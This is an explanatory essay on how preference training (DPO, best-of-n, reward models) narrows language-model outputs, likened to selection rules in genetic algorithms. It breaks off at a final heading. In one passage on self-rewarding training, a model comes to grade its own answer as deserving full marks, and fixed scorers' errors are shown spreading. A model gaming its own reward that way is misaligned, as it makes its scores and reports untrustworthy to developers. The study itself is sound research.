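# Selection pressure and the loss of diversity when language models are trained on their own ranked answers

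## How a model is trained on its own ranked answers

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program picks one at random according to those probabilities. As a result, the model usually gives different answers when asked the same question twice.

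Developers first train a language model to predict a huge body of text. They then turn it into a usable assistant in a stage called post-training, much of which consists of training the model on its own output. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, describes the modern recipe as many rounds in which the model generates new answers, a reward model or another language model scores them, and the model learns from them. A reward model is a network that gives an answer a single number as a proxy for human preference.

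This training looks a lot like selective breeding. A judge picks the good answers from a population, and the next population resembles the ones picked. Hard selection reduces the variety in a herd, and a breeder who selects for a misleading sign of quality ends up with animals that have the sign. Similarly, a language model's answers to a given prompt grow more alike, and features that the scorer happens to favour become more common whether or not they improve the answers. How much of this is due to selection is less clear than the resemblance suggests, because training a model on its own text can reduce variety even without ranking.

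### One round on one prompt

Take the prompt "Suggest a name for a small bakery and say why". The current model answers it four times, and a scorer gives each answer a number. (The answers and scores are invented.)

| Answer | Score | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| "The Golden Loaf", with a warm paragraph of reasons | 2.1 | chosen |
| "The Golden Crust", with one sentence of reasons | 1.9 | dropped |
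| "Crumb", because it is short | 1.2 | dropped |
| "Ovenbird", after a bird whose nest looks like a clay oven | 0.7 | rejected |

The best and worst answers to a prompt form a preference pair, in which the best is marked chosen and the worst rejected. The two in the middle are not used. The best answer can also be paired with a random one, but Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, call best-versus-worst the common choice. Some developers also require a minimum gap between the two scores, which reduces the number of usable pairs. In *What Matters in Preference Post-Training of Continuous Autoregressive Speech Language Models* (2026), which applies the recipe to generated speech, 12,867 of 20,160 comparisons between candidates for the same prompt had a gap of at least 0.1, and only 2,978 had a gap of at least 0.5.

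The developers build such pairs for thousands of prompts and train the model on them, usually with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. The new model then answers prompts. If the training worked, names with "Golden" in them now come up more often, ovenbirds hardly appear, and the scorer ranks a narrower set of candidates. One cycle of sampling, scoring, pairing and training is called a round.

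Offline training uses long rounds, in which developers sample a whole dataset from one version of the model and train on all of it before sampling again. Online training uses short rounds, with new answers sampled at every training step. Lanchantin and colleagues describe online training as more prone to collapse because the training data narrows as fast as the model does. In their test, where a model had to invent random characters, the model lost more variety with online DPO than with offline DPO.

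### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the method as a shortcut. The established route, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a reward model to human comparisons and then runs a separate reinforcement learning stage to raise the reward. DPO trains on the pairs directly, by minimising this quantity, averaged over all pairs:

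$$
L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big( \beta \, [\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)] \big), \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}
$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w the chosen answer (w for winning) and y_l the rejected one (l for losing). π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training, with weights θ, assigns to the whole answer y. π_ref is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen earlier version, often the model before preference training. The ratio ρ(y) is therefore the factor by which y has become more or less probable than under the reference. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Beta (β) is a positive number, set by hand by the developers, that controls how strongly training penalises movement away from the reference model.

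At the start the model and its reference are identical, so both ratios equal 1, both logarithms are zero, σ(0) is one half, and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of "The Golden Loaf" and halves that of "Ovenbird". The odds between them change by a factor of four, but with β at 0.1, a common setting, the loss only falls to about 0.63. To raise σ to 0.9, the odds must change by a factor of nine when β is 1, and by nine to the tenth power, about 3.5 billion, when β is 0.1. Small changes to each token can produce a change this large, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the chosen answer has 200 tokens and the rejected answer's probability stays the same, each token in the chosen answer needs to become about 12 per cent more probable.

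The gradient of the loss, which sets the direction of each training step, pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. Each pair is weighted by how far the model currently is from ranking the two answers correctly, so a pair it already ranks correctly by a wide margin adds little.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for tying the model to a reference. The tie keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer. How well it prevents collapse depends on β. In the idealised objective behind DPO, the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to the answer's probability under the reference, multiplied by the exponential of its reward divided by β. A lower β therefore puts more probability on the top answers and leaves less variety,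 as Lanchantin and colleagues point out. A higher β preserves more variety but also keeps the model closer to the original, which people liked less.

When training is repeated over several rounds, the developers can keep the original model as the reference throughout or make each new model the reference for the next round. If they update the reference, the penalty starts again from zero each round and the multiplications compound, so the model can move far from the original even if β keeps the change in each round small. With an unchanging scorer, ten rounds at a β of 1, each trained to its optimum, would produce exactly the same model as a single round at a β of 0.1.

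### Who does the scoring

A fixed reward model scores answers the same way in every round. Its developers ask people to compare pairs of answers, train the model so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people prefer, and then freeze it. The compared answers came from an earlier language model, and over successive rounds the current one moves towards text unlike any of them. Any mistakes the reward model makes on such text remain uncorrected and push the language model in the same direction each round.

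Developers can instead retrain the reward model between rounds. Collecting new human comparisons of the latest answers gives them a chance to correct a mistake before it has spread far, but it takes human time. Using another language model to label the answers takes less human time, but the labels reflect that model's biases. Pairs are self-labelled if their labels come from a reward model or from the trained model itself, with no new human judgement in the round. Training on self-labelled pairs makes the loop closed.

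The model can also judge its own answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) prompted a model to score its answers out of five. Training the model then changes the scorer too. It may get better at judging, or it may start giving higher scores to whatever kinds of answers it has started to write.

A toy experiment gives some idea of how loosely constrained the second case can be. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, give its own answers a reward from 0 to 9 with no criteria. Zhong trained it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer against others sampled for the same prompt. Sixty runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, with one of two wordings for the request for a score. The results varied widely: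 some runs produced claims of human-like feelings, some produced hyphenated word salad, and one came to produce statements that its answer deserved full marks. Zhong did not test which design choices mattered, so the details should not be given much weight. Still, only chance distinguished runs with the same wording, which suggests that without an outside standard, small early accidents can determine what gets selected.

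### The correspondence with evolution

The parts of the loop line up with the parts of an evolving population as follows.

| In the training loop | In evolution | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| An answer | An individual | Close; the answers to one prompt form one population |
| The answer's score | Fitness | Close to breeding, where a judge decides who reproduces; in nature, fitness is reproductive success itself |
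| A round | A generation | Close, though one can also count each training step as a generation |
| The training step | Inheritance | Loose: no answer gets copied, and training only makes similar answers more probable |
| Random sampling | Variation | Loose: sampling draws on what the model can already produce, with no separate source of mutations |

The biggest mismatch is in the row on inheritance. Animals carry their own genes, so breeding sheep in one valley does not change the sheep in the next. But a model's answers all come from one shared set of weights, so a training step that favours one answer also shifts every other answer, including answers to prompts that were not used in that step.

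Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on mathematics questions with a reward for the correct final answer, and counted how many different final answers each model gave to each question during training. For comparison, they drew the same number of answers from the models before training. When a model has never answered a question correctly, all its answers to that question have earned a reward of zero, so the reward does not favour any of them. Yet variety on these unsolved questions fell below that of the starting models, which would not have happened if training on one question had no effect on the others. The loss of variety on questions the models could solve had spread to those they could not. This is important for the evolutionary reading because it shows that the population of answers to a question can lose variety without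 any selection among them.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for reinforcement learning in which an answer's probability grows in proportion to its current value times a kind of fitness, a form biologists call replicator dynamics. The fitness term sums over answers to all the training prompts, each weighted by how strongly a training step on it changes the probability of the answer in question. The biological analogy therefore still holds when answers share weights, but an answer's fitness also depends on training on other answers, including those to other prompts.

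A few authors have explicitly described this training in evolutionary terms. In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) coined the phrase "selection-induced diversity collapse". They borrowed the pairing of selection and variation from evolutionary computation, which solves problems by simulating populations of candidate solutions. In late 2026, several groups studied how traits spread. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treated prompt-answer pairs as members of a population and arrived at the Price equation, biology's formula for how the average of a trait changes under selection. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) uses part of the same equation for prediction. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and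 Redwood Research, offers a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

Most of the relevant evidence, though, comes from people who weren't making this comparison. Researchers in evolutionary computation worked out how selection rules behave in simulated populations. The people who designed preference training worried mainly about quality and stability, and a separate set of papers measures how varied the output of finished models is. Connecting these literatures takes some inference, which can fail wherever the table matches two things only loosely.

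### Ways of measuring diversity

Whether answers have become more similar depends on the measure. One measure, Shannon entropy, is the sum of −p log₂ p over all distinct answers, where p is the probability of each answer. It is zero bits when the model always gives the same answer and two bits when it gives four answers equally often. Long answers almost never repeat word for word, so researchers compute their entropy over single words or tokens instead.

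Several measures compare wording. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and the distinct n-gram score divides the number of different n-grams in a set of answers by the total number. Longer texts repeat themselves more, which lowers their score. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) uses a version that corrects for length. Another measure, self-BLEU, is based on BLEU, a score first used for machine translation that measures how many n-grams a text shares with a reference text. Self-BLEU uses the model's other answers as the references, so a high value means little variety.

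Embedding distance is meant to measure differences in meaning. A second network turns each answer into a vector, placing similar texts close together, and the score is the average distance between the vectors. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) also reports the Vendi score, which converts the same similarities into an effective number of different answers. This number is 1 if sixteen answers are identical and 16 if they are all unrelated.

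Some variety is just error, and losing it is not a problem. Where a program can check answers, researchers can count only the distinct correct ones or, as Karouzos and colleagues do, measure the embedding distance among correct answers alone. For questions with a single right result, researchers compare the different ways of reaching it. Song and colleagues count distinct final answers, whether right or wrong. This is practical because their starting models gave fewer than 50 distinct final answers per question on average, even with many samples.

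Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, and it measures variety only indirectly. For example, if one model gets each of two questions right half the time, and another always gets the first right and never the second, both have a pass@1 of 50 per cent. With sixteen attempts, the first model almost always solves both questions, while the second is still at 50 per cent. A pass@k that falls while pass@1 holds or rises is therefore a sign that alternatives have disappeared. But a high pass@k doesn't show that alternatives remain, because, as Lanchantin and colleagues note, a model can score perfectly on measures of this kind while giving the same good answer every time.

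Diversity can rise by one of these measures and fall by another. Suppose a model answers the prompt "Name a prime number below 100" sixteen times. Before training, eleven of the answers are 7 and the other five are five different primes. After training, there are four primes, each given four times. The number of distinct correct answers has fallen from six to four because the model has lost rare answers, but entropy has risen from 1.62 bits to 2 because no single answer dominates any more. Pass@1 and pass@16 are 100 per cent before and after, so they show neither change.

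The same thing happens with real models. Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, trained the small model GPT-2 on its own text for nine generations. In samples of 13,000 words, the last model used 24 per cent fewer different words than the first, but its collision entropy, a relative of Shannon entropy that gives more weight to common words, rose by 0.91 bits. Karouzos and colleagues found two measures of diversity moving even further in opposite directions in Olmo 3, a family of open models, when they compared the base model with the version trained to reason before answering. On story prompts, the distinct n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The stories had become more similar in meaning even though their wording was more varied, so the n-gram score alone would have shown a gain in diversity.

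A claim that diversity fell therefore needs to specify which kind of diversity. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) lists what different studies have meant by the word, and one of its cases, a study of code generation by Shypula and colleagues, runs counter to the usual finding that preference training reduces diversity. Models trained on preferences wrote programs that varied less in wording and syntax, but the programs that met a quality threshold varied more in meaning, mostly because more of the models' programs were valid.

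Diversity can also be measured either within a prompt or across prompts. Kirk and colleagues sampled sixteen answers to each of 500 prompts. They measured within-prompt variety by scoring each set of sixteen and averaging the results, and across-prompt variety by scoring the first answers to all 500 prompts together. Compared with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, RLHF reduced within-prompt variety sharply and across-prompt variety less. Diversity collapse usually means a loss of within-prompt variety. A model with one stock answer for each prompt has collapsed completely by that standard, but its answers can still look varied across prompts because the prompts differ. A stock phrase that appears in the answers to every prompt lowers across-prompt variety as well, so that measure is more useful for spotting habits that selection by a scorer has produced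 throughout the model's answers.

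## What evolutionary computation found about selection rules

The best-known method in evolutionary computation, the genetic algorithm, starts with a set of random candidate solutions, such as routes for a delivery van. In each generation, a program gives every candidate a fitness score and picks some as parents. It then makes new candidates by mixing two parents (recombination) and changing a few details at random (mutation). Selection is the step that picks the parents, and it uses only the scores. Stillwell (2001) points out in a thesis that results about selection therefore apply whatever the candidates are. They might also apply to a language model's answers, although inheritance works differently there.

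### Four selection rules

A selection rule turns an individual's score into a probability p that one draw picks it as a parent. In a population of N individuals, the program makes N draws to fill the next generation, so an individual produces an average of Np copies.

Under proportional selection, an individual's chance is its share of the total fitness f:

$$
p_i = \frac{f_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j}
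$$

For about fifteen years genetic algorithms used nothing else, according to Stillwell, partly because the rule seemed intuitively right.

James Baker brought linear ranking into the field in 1985. The program sorts the population, throws the scores away and assigns chances by position. If the worst individual has rank k = 1 and the best has rank k = N, then

$$
p_k = \frac{1}{N}\left(\eta + (2 - 2\eta)\,\frac{k-1}{N-1}\right)
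$$

The programmer sets η, the average number of copies the worst individual receives, to a value between 0 and 1. The best individual receives 2 − η copies on average, so no individual averages more than two.

In tournament selection, the program draws s individuals at random, keeps the best of them, and repeats this until the next generation is full. The individual of rank k wins if all s contestants rank no higher than k, but not all of them rank below it:

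$$
p_k = \frac{k^s - (k-1)^s}{N^s}
$$

In a large population the best individual can expect about s copies.

Truncation selection is what plant breeders do. They keep the best fraction τ of the population, discard the rest, and give every survivor the same chance:

$$
p_k = \frac{1}{\tau N} \ \text{ for the best } \tau N \text{ individuals, and } 0 \text{ for the others}
$$

The four invented bakery names from the earlier example show how much the choice of selection rule matters. Each entry is the chance that a single draw picks that name.

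| Answer | Score | Proportional | Linear ranking (η = 0) | Tournament of two | Truncation (best half) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Golden Loaf" | 2.1 | 36% | 50% | 44% | 50% |
| "The Golden Crust" | 1.9 | 32% | 33% | 31% | 50% |
| "Crumb" | 1.2 | 20% | 17% | 19% | 0% |
| "Ovenbird" | 0.7 | 12% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The scorer rated the Loaf and the Crust only 0.2 apart, so proportional selection treats them almost equally. Linear ranking gives the Loaf 50% more copies than the Crust. "Ovenbird" has a real chance of being selected only under proportional selection.

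The columns for linear ranking and tournaments are similar, and the chances are exactly the same if the two contestants must be different individuals. In 1991, Goldberg and Deb proved in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* that the two rules agree in expectation, and that the match extends to weaker versions in which the better contestant wins only with some probability above one half. A tournament never sorts the population or computes a rank, but it is still a form of rank-based selection because only the order of the contestants' scores decides who wins.

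### Why the scale of the scores matters

If two individuals have fitnesses of 1 and 2, proportional selection gives them shares of 1/3 and 2/3. Adding 10 to both scores changes the shares to 11/23 and 12/23, or about 0.48 and 0.52. This almost eliminates selection, even though the difference in fitness is unchanged.

Proportional selection is awkward for any score without a natural zero, including scores from reward models, whose training only fixes the differences between scores. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change which answers people prefer, but it would change each answer's chance of being selected. The rule also doesn't work with negative scores.

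Programmers found several fixes. One is to subtract the worst recent fitness from every score. Another is to measure each score by its distance from the population's mean, in standard deviations. Stillwell gives a version of this called sigma scaling, in which an individual one standard deviation above the mean gets 1.5 copies on average, whatever the mean is. A third is to apply the exponential function to the scores before selection. An individual that scores one point higher than another is then about 2.7 times as likely to be selected, whether the scores are 1 and 2 or 11 and 12.

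Rank-based rules don't require the scores to be corrected, because changing the scores without changing their order leaves each candidate's chance of selection the same. Stillwell gives another reason to prefer these rules. A fitness of 0.5 is better than one of 0.4 but not necessarily 25 per cent better, yet proportional selection makes it 25 per cent more likely to be chosen.

The scaling problem also arises when no one adds a constant. As a population improves, all its fitnesses rise and the differences between them shrink relative to the total, so selection pressure weakens late in a run. The lecture slides *Evolutionary Computing*, adapted from a textbook by Eiben and Smith, list this among the faults of proportional selection.

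### How hard a rule selects

Blickle and Thiele (1996) used a common framework to compare tournament, truncation and ranking selection, calculating how strongly each rule selects and how much of the population it discards. They assumed that fitness in the population follows a normal distribution, as population geneticists had long done.

Researchers in evolutionary computation mainly measure selection rules by selection intensity, which is the rise in mean fitness after one round of selection, divided by the standard deviation of fitness before that round. For a tournament of size s, it equals the expected value of the largest of s draws from a standard normal distribution. For linear ranking, it is (1 − η)/√π, which is at most about 0.56. For truncation, it is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off, divided by the fraction τ that survives. Cantú-Paz uses selection intensity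 in *Selection Intensity in Genetic Algorithms with Generation Gaps* to predict how many steps a population needs to converge on a single solution.

Blickle and Thiele also defined the loss of diversity as the proportion of individuals that leave no copies. Baker had used the complement of this proportion in 1985, calling it "percent involvement". The table gives values for large populations with a fitness variance of 1 before selection.

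| Rule | Selection intensity | Variance of fitness afterwards | Loss of diversity, Blickle and Thiele's estimate | Loss of diversity, Motoki's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random copying | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.368 |
| Linear ranking, η = 0 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.250 | 0.432 |
| Tournament of 2 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.250 | 0.432 |
| Tournament of 5 | 1.16 | 0.45 | 0.535 | 0.606 |
| Tournament of 10 | 1.54 | 0.34 | 0.697 | 0.733 |
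| Truncation, best 50% | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.500 | 0.568 |
| Truncation, best 30% | 1.16 | 0.26 | 0.700 | 0.711 |

The last two columns disagree because the original estimates were too low, as *Calculating the Expected Loss of Diversity of Selection Schemes* (Motoki, 2002) found. The error is easiest to see in a tournament of two. If x is an individual's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, that individual can expect 2x copies. Blickle and Thiele added up the shortfall for everyone in the lower half, who expect less than one copy each, and got 0.25. But copies are drawn at random, so even individuals in the upper half can get none. The probability of getting none is e^(−2x), which averages (1 − e^(−2))/2, or 0.432, over the whole population.

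The correction matters most where selection is weak. If every individual has the same chance on every draw, the old estimate gives no loss, but by Motoki's calculation 1/e of the population, or 37 per cent, leaves no copies through chance alone. Repeated over generations, this loss produces drift, the random change in the shares of types. Under tournaments of two, 43 per cent leave no copies, so most of that loss would occur even without selection, though not necessarily to the same individuals.

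These figures are based on counts of individuals, so they don't translate directly into the diversity measures used for language models. If the program discards eight of sixteen identical answers, the loss of diversity in this sense is 50 per cent, even though the variety of the answers hasn't changed.

Still, the table shows that the same gain in fitness can come with different losses of variety. A tournament of five and truncation to the best 30 per cent both raise mean fitness by 1.16 standard deviations. The tournament leaves 61 per cent of individuals without copies and keeps 45 per cent of the variance in fitness, while truncation leaves 71 per cent without copies and keeps 26 per cent. A weak individual occasionally wins a tournament because its opponents are even weaker, whereas truncation always removes it. Stillwell notes the same pattern across the range of settings.

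Larger tournaments also bring diminishing returns. Going from five contestants to ten adds only 0.38 to the selection intensity, because the best of ten draws from a bell curve is usually not much better than the best of five.

### How fast the best type takes over

Selection intensity describes a single generation. To describe change over several generations, Goldberg and Deb calculated the takeover time, which is the number of generations the best type takes to fill the population through selection alone.

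Suppose the best type makes up 1 per cent of a large population, and the program runs tournaments of five. A tournament produces a copy of some other type only if all five contestants belong to other types. If P is the share of the best type, its share in the next generation is therefore

$$
P' = 1 - (1 - P)^5
$$

Under proportional selection, the size of the fitness advantage also matters. If the best type is 10 per cent fitter than the rest, the ratio of its numbers to theirs grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation.

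| Generation | Share under tournaments of five | Share under proportional selection, 10% advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 4.9% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 22% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 72% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 1.5% |
| 113 | – | 99.8% |

Tournament selection does in four generations what proportional selection does in about 113. The tournament column would be the same whether the best type were twice as fit as the others or fitter by only one part in a million.

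There is a shortcut to the tournament result. Pick any score and let Q be the share of the population that scores below it. The winner of a tournament of size s scores below it only if all s contestants do, so the next generation's share is Q^s. Another generation raises that to the power s again. After T generations,

$$
Q_T = Q_0^{\,s^T}
$$

A single tournament of size s^T in the original population gives the same result as T generations of tournaments of size s. This holds at every score, so the whole distribution of scores is the same, including the share of the best type. Four generations of tournaments of five are therefore equivalent to keeping the best of 625. The effect on fitness is less dramatic. The best of 625 draws from a bell curve lies about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, while four gains of 1.16, the gain from the first tournament of five, would add up to more than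 4.6. Later generations gain less because earlier ones have already used up much of the variation.

Proportional selection compounds too, but more slowly. Goldberg and Deb showed that T generations of it have the same effect as one generation with every fitness raised to the power T. When fitnesses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this gives the same distribution as one tournament of size T + 1. Each generation of proportional selection therefore adds one contestant to the equivalent tournament, while each generation of tournaments of size s multiplies the number of contestants by s. In a population of 256 such individuals, copies of the best one fill all places but one after between ten and eleven generations of tournaments of two, compared with about 1,400 generations of proportional selection.

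The identity depends on several assumptions:

- Copying is perfect, so every offspring has exactly its parent's score.
- Mutation and recombination add no new variation.
- The scorer does not change between generations.
- The population is large enough for actual shares to match expected ones.

The last condition fails most obviously when the best type begins as a single individual. With independent draws, it leaves no copies in the first generation about 14 per cent of the time under tournaments of two, and about a third of the time under proportional selection with a 10 per cent advantage. Takeover times indicate how long selection has different types to choose between before mutation becomes the main source of new ones. Goldberg and Deb warn that their takeover times do not predict how soon a real genetic algorithm will find the best solution, because it has to build that solution first.

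Preference training fits the first two conditions poorly because each round samples new answers instead of copying old ones. So s^T describes the pace of selection alone, and a loop with weak inheritance will lose diversity more slowly than the formula implies unless something besides selection also reduces it.

### The case for ranking and the case against it

Baker introduced ranking partly to protect diversity, although the takeover times suggest that ranking is the rule that reduces it. Under proportional selection, a single outlier can cause premature convergence, in which the population becomes uniform before it has found a good solution.

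Early in a run, a population of 100 might contain 99 poor individuals with a fitness of 1 and one moderately good individual with a fitness of 100. Proportional selection gives the better individual about half the places in the next generation and 99 per cent in the one after, so most of the useful material in the others is lost. Under linear ranking at maximum selection pressure, the same individual has an expected two copies in the next generation and about four in the one after, and takes nine generations to reach 99 per cent. This leaves some time for recombination and mutation to produce alternatives.

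Rank selection's protection and its main weakness both come from ignoring how large the fitness gaps between candidates are. Watchmaker's *Rank Selection*, a page in the manual of a programming library for evolutionary computation, says that ranking reduces the effect of large fitness differences in early generations and amplifies small ones in later generations. A candidate ten times fitter than the next one down has the same chance of selection as it would if it were only 0.001 per cent fitter.

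Tournaments' strong response to small improvements can be useful near the end of a run, when a programmer wants the very best route for the van. Proportional selection hardly responds to them. If the best type is only 0.1 per cent fitter than the rest, proportional selection takes about 10,800 generations to raise it from 1 per cent of the population to 99.8 per cent. Tournaments of five take four generations, however small the advantage.

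Small differences in score are often errors in the score. If the errors are random and change each generation, they benefit different individuals each time and mainly speed up random turnover. An error that repeats benefits the same type in every generation, and ranking spreads that type as fast as it would spread a real improvement. A fixed reward model that slightly favours some turn of phrase makes this kind of repeated error. Proportional selection would respond slowly to such a small preference, though it would respond strongly to a large one.

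Ranking can create selection pressure even when all individuals are equally fit. Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025), in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, gave every individual the same fitness and ran selection without mutation or recombination. They used a sampling method that keeps the actual number of copies as close as possible to the expected number. Under proportional selection, every individual got exactly one copy in each generation, and no run had converged after 100,000 generations. Under exponential ranking, which is steeper than linear ranking, populations of 300 became uniform after an average of about 20 to 1,500 generations, depending on the steepness. This happened because the program had to put equal individuals in some order and then assigned more expected copies to those ranked higher. Gulayeva and colleagues recommend shuffling the population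 in each generation so that the arbitrary order does not keep favouring the same type.

Tournaments handle exact ties better because the program can pick a winner at random. In the same experiments, tournaments with replacement lost diversity at the same rate regardless of size. Tournaments lose this advantage once the scores differ in the third decimal place, as a reward model's scores usually do.

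Ranking may have received more credit than it deserved. Darrell Whitley argued for it in a 1989 paper subtitled *Why Rank-Based Allocation of Reproductive Trials is Best*. His program, Genitor, produced one offspring at a time, chose parents by rank, and replaced the worst individual with each new offspring. Goldberg and Deb calculated how fast the best type spreads in such a program while it is still rare. Its share can grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4, per generation in Genitor, compared with at most 2 under ordinary linear ranking. Even when all parents have the same chance of reproducing, its share grows by a factor of about 2.7 because only the worst individuals are removed.

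Goldberg and Deb concluded that this strong pressure could by itself account for Whitley's results, though they did not run the experiments that would have settled the question. They also suspected that Whitley had turned to large populations, and to several populations in parallel, because the pressure was making Genitor converge too early. A programmer who picks a rank-based rule still has to choose how strongly it selects. Linear ranking with η near 1 is gentler than almost anything else in use, while a tournament of 30 is severe. The rule for removing individuals contributes as much to the strength of selection as the rule for choosing parents.

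Even when the scores are accurate, strong selection can also make a feature universal that contributes little to fitness, because it happened to occur in individuals that were good for other reasons. Goldberg and Deb describe this as a common failure of genetic algorithms. Early on, features with large effects on fitness determine which individuals reproduce, and the minor features of those individuals spread by chance. By the time individuals no longer differ in the major features and selection could act on the minor ones, the better version of a minor feature may no longer exist, and only mutation can bring it back. Slower selection reduces the risk by giving recombination more time to separate the minor features from the major ones.

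Neither Goldberg and Deb nor Stillwell, writing ten years later, found a general answer to how strongly a program should select. Goldberg and Deb listed opposing options: select slowly to avoid mistakes, or select quickly and rely on mutation to restore what was lost. Stillwell looked for answers to particular problems by using one genetic algorithm to evolve the selection rule of another. On a very easy problem, filling a string of bits with ones, the evolved rule gave few offspring to the bottom 80 per cent of the population. Such severe selection does little harm when every improvement leads towards the same solution.

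### When it helps to favour worse individuals

Corus, Lissovoi and colleagues (2021), in *On Steady-State Evolutionary Algorithms and Selective Pressure*, studied TwoMax, a problem with two optimal solutions. Each individual is a string of n bits, and its fitness is the distance between its number of ones and n/2. The optimal solutions are all ones and all zeros, which differ in every bit, and a population that finds only one of them has missed half of the optimal solutions.

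The algorithm in the study picks one parent per step, mutates it, adds the offspring to the population and removes the worst individual. Corus and colleagues proved that if every individual has the same chance of becoming a parent, the population will almost certainly need time that grows exponentially with n to find both solutions. A larger population does not help unless its size grows faster than any power of n. Even without favouring better parents, removing the worst individual provides enough selection for one side to take over soon after the start, long before the population is near either solution.

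They then reversed the usual preference by always choosing the worst individual as the parent. With a population somewhat larger than n, the algorithm found both solutions efficiently. Whichever side has fallen behind gets the next chance to improve, so neither side gets far enough ahead to drive out the other.

The same rule, always choosing the worst individual as the parent, can fail when one slope leads to a poor solution. Corus and colleagues tested it on a variant of TwoMax in which one slope is cut short, so that its peak is worse than the solution on the other side. Individuals that reach the shorter peak cannot easily improve. Eventually they become the worst in the population, and the algorithm keeps choosing them as parents to no effect. It got stuck this way in about half the runs. A milder version, which Corus and colleagues call inverse tournament selection, draws a small group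 at random and picks the worst member as the parent. It worked on both problems. It also did better than giving every individual an equal chance on test cases of two standard hard problems, one in logic and one in packing items under several limits at once. The paper's subtitle, *Why Inverse Rank-Based Allocation of Reproductive Trials is Best*, is a reply to the subtitle of Whitley's 1989 paper.

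Other methods preserve diversity by changing the criteria for selection. Niching makes similar individuals compete mainly with each other, and novelty search rewards individuals for being different. Hutter and Legg proposed favoring individuals with rare fitness levels, whether high or low.

Unlike most of these rules, inverse selection is used in an algorithm that never removes its best individuals, so it can concentrate on the worst without losing what it has already found. Corus and colleagues cite a proof that when each generation completely replaces the last, an algorithm with too little selection pressure needs exponential time even if there is only one solution to find. A language model in training is closer to this second kind of algorithm, because each round's answers come from the new weights, and a good answer from an earlier round survives only if the model can still produce it.

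## Which selection rule each training method applies

Every training method determines how an answer's probability changes with its score, so each one applies a selection rule, though papers on preference training seldom mention selection rules. The rule is easiest to derive in an idealised case with one prompt, a model that can change the probability of each answer independently, and training that runs until it reaches the best possible value of its objective. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly.

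The table applies three methods to the four bakery names. It assumes that the model starts with a 25 per cent chance of giving each name and never gives any other.

| Answer | Score | Imitate the best of four | Keep scores above 1.5 | Reward with a penalty, β = 1 | The same after ten rounds, with the reference reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Golden Loaf" | 2.1 | 68% | 50% | 40% | 88% |
| "The Golden Crust" | 1.9 | 25% | 50% | 33% | 12% |
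| "Crumb" | 1.2 | 6% | 0% | 16% | 0.01% |
| "Ovenbird" | 0.7 | 0.4% | 0% | 10% | under 0.001% |

### Imitating the best answers

The simplest method samples n answers to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest score and trains the model to imitate it. This is tournament selection with n contestants, so T rounds have the same effect as one round that keeps the best of n^T answers.

The usual measure of how far training has moved a model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, take answers from the new model, find the factor by which each has become more probable than it was before, and average the logarithms of these factors. The result is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n, let u be an answer's position in the ranking of everything the old model might say, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Keeping the best of n multiplies the probability of an answer at position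 u by nu^(n−1), so

$$
\text{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}
$$

This gives 0.64 for the best of four, 1.84 for the best of 16 and 4.55 for the best of 256. The divergence grows slowly with sample size but quickly with the number of rounds, because each round multiplies the effective n. Ten rounds of keeping the best of four bring it to about 12.9. The formula assumes that the n samples are all different. If some answers are likely to repeat, the divergence is smaller (0.59 for the four bakery names), and a model that always gives the same answer does not change.

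Another simple method, truncation selection, keeps every answer above some threshold and imitates all of them equally. If a fraction τ of the answers pass, each of those answers becomes 1/τ times as probable, and the KL divergence is log(1/τ). Tournaments of five and truncation to the best 30 per cent both raise the mean score by 1.16 standard deviations, but truncation changes the model more, with a divergence of 1.20 compared with 0.81 for the tournaments.

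Fixing the fraction and fixing the threshold have different effects over several rounds. If developers keep the best 30 per cent in every round, selection continues as long as scores differ. A fixed threshold treats all passing answers alike, so selection stops once every answer passes. Developers who keep all solutions with the correct final answer are using a fixed threshold, so in the idealised case their second round changes nothing.

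### Maximising reward with a penalty

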